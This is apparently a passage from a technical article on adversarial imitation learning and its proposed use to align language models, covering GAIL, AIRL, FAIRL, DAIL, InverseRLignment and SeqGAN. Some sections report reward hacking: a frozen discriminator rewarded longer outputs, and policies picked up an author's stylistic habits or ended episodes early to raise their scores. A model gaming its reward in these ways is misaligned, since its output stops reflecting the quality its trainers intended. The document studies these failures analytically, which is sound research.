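With reward ln u and β = 1, the exponential equals u. A single update therefore multiplies the old policy's probabilities by u, giving 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is exactly the expert's distribution.

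With β = 2, the update multiplies by the square root of u and gives about (0.678, 0.214, 0.107). Reverse KL falls from 0.237 to 0.081, and a second round with a fresh discriminator gives (0.595, 0.299, 0.106). If the penalty is too weak, the update overshoots. With β = 0.5, the policy becomes (0.155, 0.795, 0.050), and reverse KL rises to 0.330.

The right weight β depends on the reward. At β = 1, the GAN's reward moves the policy to (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), exactly halfway to the expert, while the forward KL reward makes it overshoot the expert and land at (0.207, 0.756, 0.038).

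We can see why ln u and a weight of 1 fit together by writing out what the policy maximises:

E_π[ln(P/π_old) − ln(π/π_old)] = E_π[ln(P/π)]

The old policy cancels, leaving minus the reverse KL between the new policy and the expert. Arenz and Neumann show that AIRL already makes this update. Its reward contains the policy's log-probability, which changes during the policy step and acts as a KL penalty of weight 1. In control tasks the cancellation is incomplete, because a new policy also visits different states. Arenz and Neumann prove that the objective is still a valid bound there, so with an optimal discriminator, any policy that improves the objective also has a lower reverse KL, however much the policy changes.

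Actual training only approximates this calculation, partly because a network that changes its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others.

### FAIRL's forward KL reward

Ghasemipour and colleagues, by contrast, argued that f-MAX can't minimise forward KL, because the reward u has an average of 1 under every policy and so provides no signal. The average is indeed 1 in the example: 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1. But it stays at 1 only if u is recomputed whenever the policy changes, and the discriminator is fixed during the policy step. If the policy moves one percentage point of probability from "Yes, gladly" to "Yes, probably", the average reward under the fixed discriminator rises from 1 to 1.034. The same change lowers the true forward KL from 0.320 to 0.288, so the reward does provide a signal in the right direction.

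FAIRL replaces u with the reward −u ln u. The average of this reward under the current policy is minus the forward KL, −0.320 here, which seems to justify it, but the same objection applies. In general, −f(u) gives the right value for the divergence but the wrong gradient, because it lacks the term u f′(u).

FAIRL's reward peaks at u = 1/e, about 0.37, and falls as u increases further. It gives +0.294 to "Yes, gladly", 0 to "No, sorry" and −5.545 to "Yes, probably", the one response the policy should use more. An update with β = 1 nearly eliminates that response and raises forward KL from 0.320 to about 2.55. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists u as the forward KL reward obtained from the variational bound, which agrees with the derivation above.

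Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the odd shape and interpreted it as making the policy cover the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. FAIRL imitated well in their experiments, possibly because an untrained robot mostly does things the expert hardly ever does. Its density ratios then lie below the peak, where FAIRL's reward rises with u.

### When the game converges

Ghasemipour and colleagues claim that the policy's occupancy in f-MAX converges to the expert's if the discriminator is optimal in every round. They take the proof from the original GAN paper. Arenz and Neumann point out that the argument also requires sufficiently small policy updates.

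In the Friday example, the policy can fail to converge even with an optimal discriminator. If the policy fully maximises its reward in each round, with no penalty, it first puts all its probability on "Yes, probably". The next optimal discriminator scores the other two responses higher, so the policy moves all its probability to one of those, and it keeps switching forever. With reward ln u, a KL penalty of weight 1 removes the need for small steps, but the discriminator must still be accurate, and GAIL's single gradient step per round doesn't guarantee that.

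Arenz and Neumann also built a version of their method that learns from stored demonstrations alone. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it worked best with 10,000 policy updates per round, while ValueDice, a similar method that solves a saddle-point problem, worked best with one update per round. This fits the theory, although the tuning covers only two algorithms.

### What the final reward reveals about the expert's goals

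At the saddle point the policy matches the expert, so u = 1 everywhere and the reward is constant. Its value is −1 for reverse KL, ln 2 for the original GAN and 1 for forward KL. If one of the policy's responses had a higher reward than another, the policy could increase its expected reward by producing that response more often, so the game wouldn't be at a saddle point.

A constant final reward is what we want for imitation, because the policy should stop changing once it matches the expert. But it is useless as a description of the expert's goals, since training a new policy on it would not favor any response over another. Fu and colleagues raise this objection against GAIL, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not fully classify GAIL as IRL because it doesn't recover the reward. The reward is also constant only where the discriminator had data. Its output is arbitrary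 for responses that neither the expert nor the policy gives.

AIRL was designed to retain the information. Its discriminator has the form

D = e^F / (e^F + π)

where F is a learned function and π is the policy's probability, which the trainer knows and inserts. At the saddle point D is ½, so e^F must equal the expert's probability. In the Friday example F becomes −0.693, −0.916 and −2.303, the same reward that maximum-entropy IRL gives. D no longer contains any information about the expert at that point, but F does.

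F only records how often the expert does each thing, so it is still not a goal in the ordinary sense. In control tasks it equals the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the expert can usually expect in that state. The advantage depends on the surroundings. If the expert always turned left to get around a wall, F rewards turning left, and it will lead the robot into the wall if the wall is moved to the left side.

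Fu and colleagues split F into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) to separate the reward from the environment's dynamics, so that h can absorb the shaping. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant when that reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.

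They tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a maze whose wall had moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a second test, the demonstrations came from a four-legged "ant", and the new policy had to control an ant with two disabled legs. State-only AIRL scored 130.3, well above the −58.8 of the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant, but far below the 315.5 from training directly on the true reward. The restriction also lowered AIRL's score on HalfCheetah, where the environment did not change, from 1,840 to 892.

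Text doesn't satisfy the conditions of the theorem. Every prefix has exactly one predecessor, so the links join only prefixes that are identical except for their last token. Making the reward depend only on the state would barely constrain it anyway, because each new prefix includes the token just chosen. A language model trained this way can learn to respond as the expert does, but its discriminator won't isolate what the expert was trying to achieve.

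### Control tasks with few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The experts were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the larger locomotion tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT, never exceeded 60 percent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher, where an arm moves to a target.

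GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the simulator. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as much interaction as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. They suggested reducing this by training the policy first with behavioural cloning.

AIRL and GAIL perform about equally when the environment doesn't change. In Fu and colleagues' tests with 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on the ant to GAIL's 1,359, and 1,840 on HalfCheetah to GAIL's 1,643.

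Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why these methods beat cloning, given that both would recover the expert exactly at their optimum. One possible explanation was that adversarial methods match the states the expert visits as well as its actions there. Another was that they use divergences that are more mode-seeking than cloning's forward KL. To separate the two, they compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping every twentieth step of each. The table gives average returns over three training runs when the robot always takes the policy's most likely action.

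| Method | Demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Behaviour cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | expert on call | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

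The adversarial methods far outperform cloning, and AIRL gains little from eight times as many demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that most of the advantage comes from matching the expert's states. They based this on FAIRL, which minimises forward KL, as cloning does, but still performs far better.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because FAIRL's reward doesn't have the gradient of forward KL. DAgger provides better support. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those actions with the same forward KL as cloning. Changing only the states was enough to match or beat AIRL. But DAgger had far more help from the expert, which labelled 8,000 steps in each of 200 rounds.

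Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the gap. Cloning did worse on Walker with 32 demonstrations than with 4, so something other than a lack of data must have held it back. In Ho and Ermon's tests, cloning performed satisfactorily on all four of these robots once it had enough demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues also kept the version of each policy that earned the highest true return during training. This selection helps unstable methods most, and it would be impossible if the true reward were unknown.

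The scores also depend on whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. With sampling, AIRL's score on the ant with 4 demonstrations fell from 6,024 to 4,598. Language models usually sample too. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks can't show whether mode-seeking is better, because that would require an expert with several distinct ways of doing the task.

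### Searching for a better reward function

Since f only determines how steeply the reward rises, Chirra and colleagues searched for a good shape by trial and error. They began with four known reward functions, written as short programs, and had GPT-4.1-mini combine pairs of them into new ones. They used each candidate to train a policy on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the expert. They measured this by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours.

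The winner, which they named Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), is

reward = ½ · sigmoid(ln u) · [tanh(ln u) + 1]

In terms of the density ratio u, this equals u³ / ((1 + u)(1 + u²)). It rises from 0 to 1 and gives 0.108, 0.753 and 0.25 to the three responses in the Friday example. In Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20 percent and raised the score by 12.5 percent compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting rewards.

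Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how little DAIL rewards poor behaviour. Most log-ratios during training lay between −1 and 0, and values near −2 came from almost random play. At a log-ratio of −2, GAIL's reward is 0.127, about a fifth of its value when policy and expert agree. DAIL's is 0.002, less than a hundredth of its value at agreement.

The derivation of the policy step suggests that DAIL's reward corresponds to a valid f-divergence, although Chirra and colleagues say it doesn't and consider the resulting lack of theoretical guarantees a limitation. For any increasing reward r(u), we can set f″(u) = r′(u)/u, which is never negative, and integrate twice to get a convex f whose reward is r plus a constant. DAIL's reward is increasing, so DAIL minimises an f-divergence, with the same conditional guarantee as GAIL. FAIRL's reward is not increasing, so this construction doesn't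 give a convex f for it. FAIRL also performed poorly in both groups of tasks that Chirra and colleagues used.

DAIL also worked on tasks other than the game it was developed on. With 10 demonstrations per task and 16 training runs, it beat the older rewards on two other simple video games. On five robot tasks, its average was higher than all of theirs, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. AIRL did badly on the video games. Chirra and colleagues think this is because its rewards were mostly negative there, so the policy could improve its total by ending the game early. Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, but it matters when the policy can choose when to stop. Language models also choose when to stop, so the problem could arise if every token earned a reward, though not if the whole response earned a single reward.

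How the discriminator was trained mattered at least as much as the reward function. Across the three video games, Chirra and colleagues compared DAIL and GAIL under five ways of regularising the discriminator, including no regularisation. DAIL did better under three of them and GAIL under two. Depending on the regulariser, GAIL's average score ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 and DAIL's from 0.61 to 0.96, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

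## The 2024 proposal to align language models this way

In March 2024, Sun wrote down the f-divergence game for language models in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes marked as work in progress. Sun and van der Schaar developed the notes into *InverseRLignment*, published that May and revised in January 2025. They argue that preference labels are noisy and expensive, and that collecting them can mean showing private data to outsiders, whereas hospitals and customer-service departments already hold records of what their experts wrote. Trainers had mostly used such demonstrations for SFT, and Sun and van der Schaar wanted to get more out of them. They derived the adversarial game for this purpose but did not carry out the adversarial training.

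### The objective and its two steps

Sun takes the objective from f-GAN and f-MAX:

min_π max_T E_demo[T(s, a)] − E_π[f*(T(s, a))]

Here s is the prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far) and a is the next token. The discriminator T assigns a number to each pair (s, a). The first term averages T over the tokens of the demonstrations, and the second averages f*(T) over the tokens of responses sampled from the policy. As in f-GAN, the best possible T makes the difference between the two terms equal to the f-divergence between the two occupancies.

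Training alternates between two updates:

1. In the inner step, the policy stays fixed and the discriminator raises E_demo[T] − E_π[f*(T)].
2. In the policy step, the discriminator stays fixed and the policy raises E_π[Σ f*(T(s, a))], the total reward over the tokens of a response.

Sun calls the version with f(u) = u ln u "FAIRL". The label is slightly inaccurate, because the policy step above then gives the reward u, not FAIRL's −u ln u.

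Summing over tokens could also cause the problem AIRL had in the video games, where negative rewards favoured stopping early. In theory, Sun's setup avoids this by treating a finished response as a state that repeats until the maximum length, so every response receives the same number of rewards. The bias would return if an implementation stopped scoring at the end of each response.

### SFT as forward KL over whole responses

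The proof that SFT belongs to the same family is short. Write P for the expert and split the forward KL for one prompt into two sums:

KL(P||π) = Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x) − Σ P(y|x) ln π(y|x)

The first sum doesn't contain the policy, so training can't change it. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the second sum, the expert's average of ln π(y|x). Since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities,

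ln π(y|x) = Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Replacing the expert's average with an average over the demonstrations gives the SFT objective exactly. (This assumes that the loss adds up the tokens of each response. Dividing each response's loss by its length gives the tokens of long responses less weight, and the result is no longer quite this divergence.)

Matching prefixes gives a different weighting. The probability of reaching the k-th token of a demonstration and writing it is the product of the first k token probabilities, so its logarithm contains the first k terms of the sum above. In a response of n tokens, the first token appears in all n prefixes and the last in only one. Token t therefore gets the weight

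(n − t + 1)/n

For four tokens, the weights are 1, ¾, ½ and ¼.

Sun's formula is off by one and gives a weight of zero to the last token, which marks the end of the response. A policy trained with those weights would not be trained to end its responses.

Sun suggests that the weighting guards against compounding errors, because an early mistake affects everything after it. But the protection is limited because the average is still only over the expert's prefixes, as in SFT.

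### The reverse-KL and Jensen-Shannon games

Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses:

KL(π||P) = E_π[ln π(y|x) − ln P(y|x)] = −E_π[ln u(y)]

To make this small, the policy has to make the average of ln u large. The log-odds of an optimal discriminator supply ln u, so the policy step is

max_π E_π[ln D(y) − ln(1 − D(y))]

and the inner step trains D as an ordinary classifier of demonstrations and policy responses.

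The notes get the sign wrong. Equation 15 maximises ln π − ln P where it should minimise it, so equation 17 has the policy minimise the discriminator's log-odds. Such a policy would favour responses that the discriminator can easily identify as the policy's own. In the Friday example it would always answer "Yes, gladly", and reverse KL would rise from 0.237 to 0.693. Equation 10 of *InverseRLignment* has the correct objective, although equation 8, from which it follows, and the token-level version in the appendix still have the wrong sign. The 2025 survey by Sun and van der Schaar repeats the faulty intermediate line but arrives at the right reward. The error is easy to correct, and Chirra and colleagues give the same log-ratio as the reward for reverse KL.

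For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the game is the same as the original GAN's, and the policy step uses GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D). Sun and van der Schaar point out that this reward ranks any set of responses in the same order as the reverse-KL reward. The two games can still train different policies, because the rewards rise at different rates as D increases.

Sun concludes that SFT suits closed-ended tasks and that the adversarial objectives suit open-ended ones, especially with few demonstrations. The notes contain no experiments to support this. The evidence for the low-data advantage comes from robot experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, and the tasks in those experiments could not show whether mode-seeking helps. One could also argue the opposite for open-ended tasks, since a mode-seeking policy may drop many of the good answers such tasks allow.

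### What changes with text

A demonstration dataset usually has one response per prompt. Sun approximates the expert's distribution by how often each response occurs in the data, so the single demonstration gets probability 1 and every other response gets 0. Forward KL still works with this estimate, but reverse KL would be infinite for any policy that could produce a different response, and the ideal discriminator would be a lookup table of the training set. The game is useful only if the discriminator generalizes across prompts.

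The reward also comes only at the end of a response, because people judge the whole answer. Sun and van der Schaar doubt that a trainer can learn a separate reward for each token, as AIRL does for each movement of a robot. Their main derivation therefore uses a discriminator that assigns one number to the complete response.

Because gradients can't pass through the sampled tokens, reinforcement learning uses this identity instead:

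∇E_π[r(y)] = E_π[r(y) ∇ln π(y|x)]

The trainer computes gradients with respect to the policy's weights and keeps r fixed. It samples responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. But a response of 128 tokens gets only one score, which doesn't show how much each token contributed.

### How a reference model moves the equilibrium

Most reinforcement learning on language models adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the policy to a fixed reference model, often the SFT model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token.

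In an adversarial game, a fixed reference also changes where training ends. If the policy matched the expert, the discriminator's reward would be constant, and only the penalty would act on the policy, pulling it back towards the reference. The expert is therefore an equilibrium only if the reference equals it.

For reverse KL we can work out the new equilibrium. The policy minimises

KL(π||P) + β KL(π||π_ref) = E_π[(1 + β) ln π − ln P − β ln π_ref]

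and the minimum is at

π ∝ P^(1/(1 + β)) · π_ref^(β/(1 + β))

This is a weighted geometric mean of the expert and the reference. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives a mixture of the same form for a student model that can read its teacher's probabilities. If the reference in the Friday example is the starting policy, the game ends here:

| Penalty β | "Yes, gladly" | "Yes, probably" | "No, sorry" | Reverse KL to the expert |
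|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.081 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.237 |

A small penalty does little harm, but with β = 1 the policy stays well short of the expert however long it trains, and an optimal discriminator can still distinguish the two. The penalty towards the previous policy in the derivation of the policy step did not keep the policy from the expert, because its anchor moved with the policy and only limited the speed of training.

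Training with a fixed reference can still reach the expert if the discriminator trains once, on the expert against the reference. Its reward is then ln(P/π_ref), and with a penalty of weight 1 the reference cancels, as the old policy did in the derivation of the policy step. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) states the same result for a known teacher, showing that scaling this reward by 1 recovers the teacher and scaling it by more goes past the teacher in the same direction. However, a frozen discriminator has to be accurate on responses far from any that the reference tends to produce, while the alternating game only needs it to be accurate on the current policy's responses.

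### Detecting the author instead of the quality

Sun and van der Schaar decided against the game partly because adversarial training has a reputation for being unstable and needing a lot of computation. They had two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, and their largest sampling runs already took 46 to 50 hours.

Their other objection is that a discriminator can tell the expert's text from the policy's without learning which answers serve the user better. The expert is usually a person or a stronger model, so its text differs from the policy's in many small habits of wording and format, and the discriminator can rely on these alone. If the policy then trains on the discriminator's scores, it may pick up only those habits, which is a form of reward hacking. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that classifiers could tell which language model had written a text about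 as accurately after another model had paraphrased or translated it as before. Summarising the text cut their accuracy by more than 38 percent, but it stayed well above chance.

In theory, the discriminator's job is to tell the expert's writing from the policy's. Once the policy has picked up one of the expert's habits, that habit no longer helps a refitted discriminator, which has to find another difference. The worry therefore applies most strongly to a discriminator that is trained once and then fixed. It still applies in the full game, because a small policy may be unable to imitate some habits, and a habit that identifies the author with near certainty can mask every other difference for as long as it persists.

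Even a perfect discriminator measures resemblance, not quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives an example with three responses worth 1, ½ and 0. The student produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, for an average of 0.275. The teacher's probabilities are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, for a better average of 0.325, but it rarely gives the middling response and often gives the worthless one. A small step that reduces reverse KL therefore shifts the student's probability away from the middling response and partly towards the worthless one, which lowers the student's average.

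### A fixed reward model in place of the game

Sun and van der Schaar wanted a reward model whose positive and negative examples come from nearly the same author. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the initial model on the demonstrations by SFT.
2. Sample a response to each training prompt from the initial model and another from the SFT model.
3. Train a classifier to tell the SFT model's responses from the initial model's.
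4. Use the classifier's log-odds as a fixed reward, either to train the policy or to pick the best of N sampled responses.

The SFT model is fine-tuned from the initial model, so the two behave alike in most ways. They differ mainly in what the SFT model learned from the demonstrations. The classifier is not trained on the demonstrations themselves.

Its ideal log-odds are ln(π_SFT/π₀), where π₀ is the initial model. Both π_SFT and π₀ are language models with known probabilities, so a trainer can compute this reward exactly, without a discriminator. The problem therefore lacks the central difficulty of the adversarial game, which is estimating a ratio whose numerator is unknown. Sun and van der Schaar compute the reward exactly in an appendix and note that this takes about three times the memory.

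The target has also changed. The reward is higher for responses that SFT made more likely, so maximising it moves the model further in the same direction. Suppose SFT took the policy in the Friday example halfway to the expert, to (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). Maximising the reward with a KL penalty towards the SFT model then gives about (0.54, 0.37, 0.09) with a penalty weight of 2, which is closer to the expert's (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). A weight of 1 gives (0.42, 0.50, 0.08), which overshoots. The reward contains no information about where the expert is, so only the penalty, or the number of samples in best-of-N sampling, determines how far the policy moves.

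Going too far may be an advantage when the aim is good answers rather than imitation. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) used a similar extrapolation to train one student model from several mathematics and programming specialists of the same size, and the student surpassed all of them. Sun and van der Schaar similarly hoped to surpass their demonstrator.

### Results on the Harmless and Helpful tasks

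The experiments use prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with separate parts for harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, but its content filter blocked many of the Harmless prompts. That left 25,600 demonstrations for 42,500 training prompts, so the data probably lack many of the worst requests. For Helpful, 42,700 of 43,800 prompts have demonstrations. The policies were small even for 2024. Harmless used GPT-2, with responses of up to 48 tokens, and Helpful used Gemma 2B, with up to 128.

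Sun and van der Schaar first compared ways of building the reward. For each test prompt they sampled N responses from the SFT model, kept the one that the reward ranked highest, and scored it with a separate public reward model. These are the Harmless results, where the win rate is against a single response generated without random sampling:

| Reward used for the selection | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Win rate, best of 50 |
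|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio, SFT to initial model | 1.926 | 2.282 | 2.383 | 83.5% |
| Classifier, SFT against initial model | 1.901 | 2.171 | 2.333 | 80.5% |
| Reward model from human preferences | 1.856 | 2.020 | 2.058 | 73.5% |
| Classifier, GPT-4 against initial model | 1.691 | 1.506 | 1.330 | 19.3% |
| Classifier, GPT-4 against SFT model | 1.664 | 1.420 | 1.306 | 16.7% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for the authorship problem. These classifiers trained on the real demonstrations, as the min-max objective prescribes, and their selections got worse the more responses they could choose from. Choosing at random would have left the score near the SFT model's 1.785. Some decline was expected, because GPT-4's own responses score only 1.704 on this measure, below the model that imitated them. But the selected responses fell far below GPT-4's level, so the classifiers were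 not picking responses that resembled GPT-4's in the way that mattered.

This is still not a failure of the game, because there was no second round for either classifier. In the game, the policy would have moved towards the features the classifier rewarded, and a new classifier would then have been trained on the policy's new outputs.

GPT-4 also compared the best-of-N selections directly. It judged each pair in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 chose it both times.

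| Task | Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | SFT-against-initial reward vs plain SFT | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless | Preference reward vs plain SFT | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Harmless | SFT-against-initial reward vs preference reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful | SFT-against-initial reward vs plain SFT | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful | Preference reward vs plain SFT | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
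| Helpful | SFT-against-initial reward vs preference reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The preference reward did just as well as the new method's 93.2 percent against the same opponent, so most of that margin probably comes from choosing among a great many samples with any reasonable reward. The comparisons between the two rewards are more informative. The new method won clearly on Harmless and lost by a smaller margin on Helpful. Matching a preference-trained reward without any preference labels is a real achievement. However, using GPT-4 both to write the demonstrations and to judge the results may have helped the new method, since its reward pushes responses further toward GPT-4's style.

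Sun and van der Schaar interpret the larger gain on Helpful as a sign that SFT's mass-covering is a disadvantage on tasks where good answers vary more. The two tasks also differed in model and response length, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

The experiments test only the first part of the min-max theory, the idea that a classifier's log-odds can serve as a reward. They don't alternate between training the discriminator and training the policy, so they don't show whether the game converges or whether the final policy matches the expert. They also can't distinguish between divergences, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which doesn't depend on the divergence when the discriminator is optimal. Sun and van der Schaar left iterative adversarial training to future work.

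### Playing the game on the same prompts

Wiliński and colleagues later trained a model with this min-max game on HH-RLHF prompts, using a discriminator that sees only eight features of each response. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, and another language model judged its responses against those of the original Qwen model. Excluding ties, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone won 79.0 percent of these comparisons.

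Wiliński and colleagues then continued training from the SFT model in two ways. With a discriminator that was trained once and then frozen, the policy learned to write longer responses, which scored higher. Its average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and its win rate was only 58.1 percent. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's responses above the expert's in more than nine out of ten random pairings. When they instead refitted the discriminator during training, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8 percent.

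That is good evidence that alternation can correct a shortcut that ruins a fixed reward. Removing length from the features also worked, with the frozen discriminator reaching 83.7 percent and the refitted one 84.6. When training started from the original model without SFT, the refitted version with all eight features reached 72.1 percent, less than SFT alone, so the game worked better after SFT than in place of it.

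Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator to learn how the expert balances the features. Starting from the SFT model, Qwen reached 73.8 percent this way, compared with 85.8 percent with the adversarial reward. Gemma 3 4B did better with the direct scores, reaching 75.9 percent compared with 61.8 percent with the adversarial reward.

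The gains after SFT may also not have come from better imitation. The distance between the policy's features and the expert's grew in the runs that started from SFT, including the one with the highest win rate, whereas it fell by about 69 percent when training started from the original Qwen model.

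## Adversarial text generation before large language models

Researchers began training text generators against a discriminator in 2016, more than seven years before Sun's notes. Most of the early systems were small recurrent networks that produced sentences without a prompt. The alternative was maximum-likelihood training, which has the same objective as SFT but can start from random weights. Like SFT, it trains the model only on prefixes of real text, but the model has to continue its own text when it generates. Many researchers blamed this mismatch, known as exposure bias, for poor output. The adversarial game avoids it because the policy trains on text it has generated.

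### SeqGAN and the scoring of unfinished sentences

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented *SeqGAN*, which they believed was the first GAN for sequences of discrete tokens. The policy was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time while keeping a running memory of it. The discriminator was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of tokens. Its output D, the probability that a finished sentence was real, served as the reward for a policy gradient, the reinforcement learning update that makes high-reward tokens more likely.

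The discriminator could only score finished sentences, so Yu and colleagues used rollouts to get a reward for each token. After every token but the last, the current policy completed the sentence N times, and the token's reward was the average score of the completions:

reward(yₜ) = (1/N) Σ D(completion n)

In the Friday example, the policy follows "Yes" with "gladly" eight times in nine and with "probably" once, so "Yes" gets an average score of 0.431 from the optimal discriminator. "No" is always followed by "sorry" and scores 0.5. The expert and the policy produce "Yes" equally often, but "Yes" gets the lower reward because the policy tends to continue it badly. The reward for a token therefore depends on how the policy currently continues the text, and it changes as the policy improves.

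Yu and colleagues trained the policy by maximum likelihood until it converged, then started the game. In the main test, a second LSTM with random weights, the "oracle", served as the expert and generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The oracle's probability P could be computed for any sequence, so they scored each policy by the average of −ln P over its samples. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and maximum likelihood 9.04, where lower is better. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by people or machines. They attributed SeqGAN's poems to people 54 percent of the time, the maximum-likelihood model's 42 percent and real poems 60 percent.

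The rollouts may not have been worth the extra computation. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) compared versions of SeqGAN on short English sentences. For grammar and clarity, human raters gave the version with rollouts 2.78 out of 5 and gave 3.49 to a simpler version trained with one score per sentence.

### How quality scores hid the loss of diversity

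The oracle score has a serious flaw. In the Friday example the expert itself would score 0.943, while a policy that always answered "Yes, gladly" would score 0.693, which counts as better. The reason is that

E_π[−ln P] = KL(π||P) + H(π)

where H is the policy's entropy. A policy can lower the score by moving closer to the expert or just by becoming less varied.

BLEU, the usual measure for real text, has the same weakness. It measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in a reference collection, so a model that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score. Human judges don't solve the problem either. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that raters usually see one sample at a time, so they can't tell when a model produces little else.

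Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed the problem by changing the sampling temperature. Temperature is a number that divides the network's raw scores for the next token before they become probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This makes text safer and more repetitive, and requires no training. The table compares published oracle scores for four adversarial models with those of one maximum-likelihood model at three temperatures.

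| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The best score belongs to a model that produces practically the same sequence every time.

For a fairer comparison, Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. Each model appears as a curve, and one model is clearly better than another if its quality is higher at every level of diversity. They also built a strong adversarial model with improvements from several earlier papers, and tried 300 configurations of it, compared with 50 of the maximum-likelihood model.

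Maximum likelihood beat every adversarial model trained by reinforcement learning, at every level of diversity, on both the synthetic data and news sentences. CoT, which avoids reinforcement learning, matched maximum likelihood on the synthetic data but did worse on the news. The news result held for two pairs of measures. The first was BLEU and self-BLEU, which measures the overlap among a model's own sentences, so a lower score means more diversity. The second used one language model trained on real text to score the samples, and another trained on the samples to score real text.

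On image captions, the maximum-likelihood model had a BLEU of 0.21 and a self-BLEU of 0.38, both better than SeqGAN's 0.18 and 0.49. On news, at a temperature of 0.8, it had 0.32 and 0.41, again better than LeakGAN's 0.27 and 0.51. But SeqGAN's news sentences were more varied than the maximum-likelihood model's, with a self-BLEU of 0.27, and much lower in quality, with a BLEU of 0.09. The curves were necessary because these scores alone can't rank those two models on news.

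Caccia and colleagues also found that the policy's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Earlier papers had therefore compared a low-entropy adversarial model with a maximum-likelihood model at its default temperature. Lowering the maximum-likelihood model's temperature would have produced at least part of the gain they reported.

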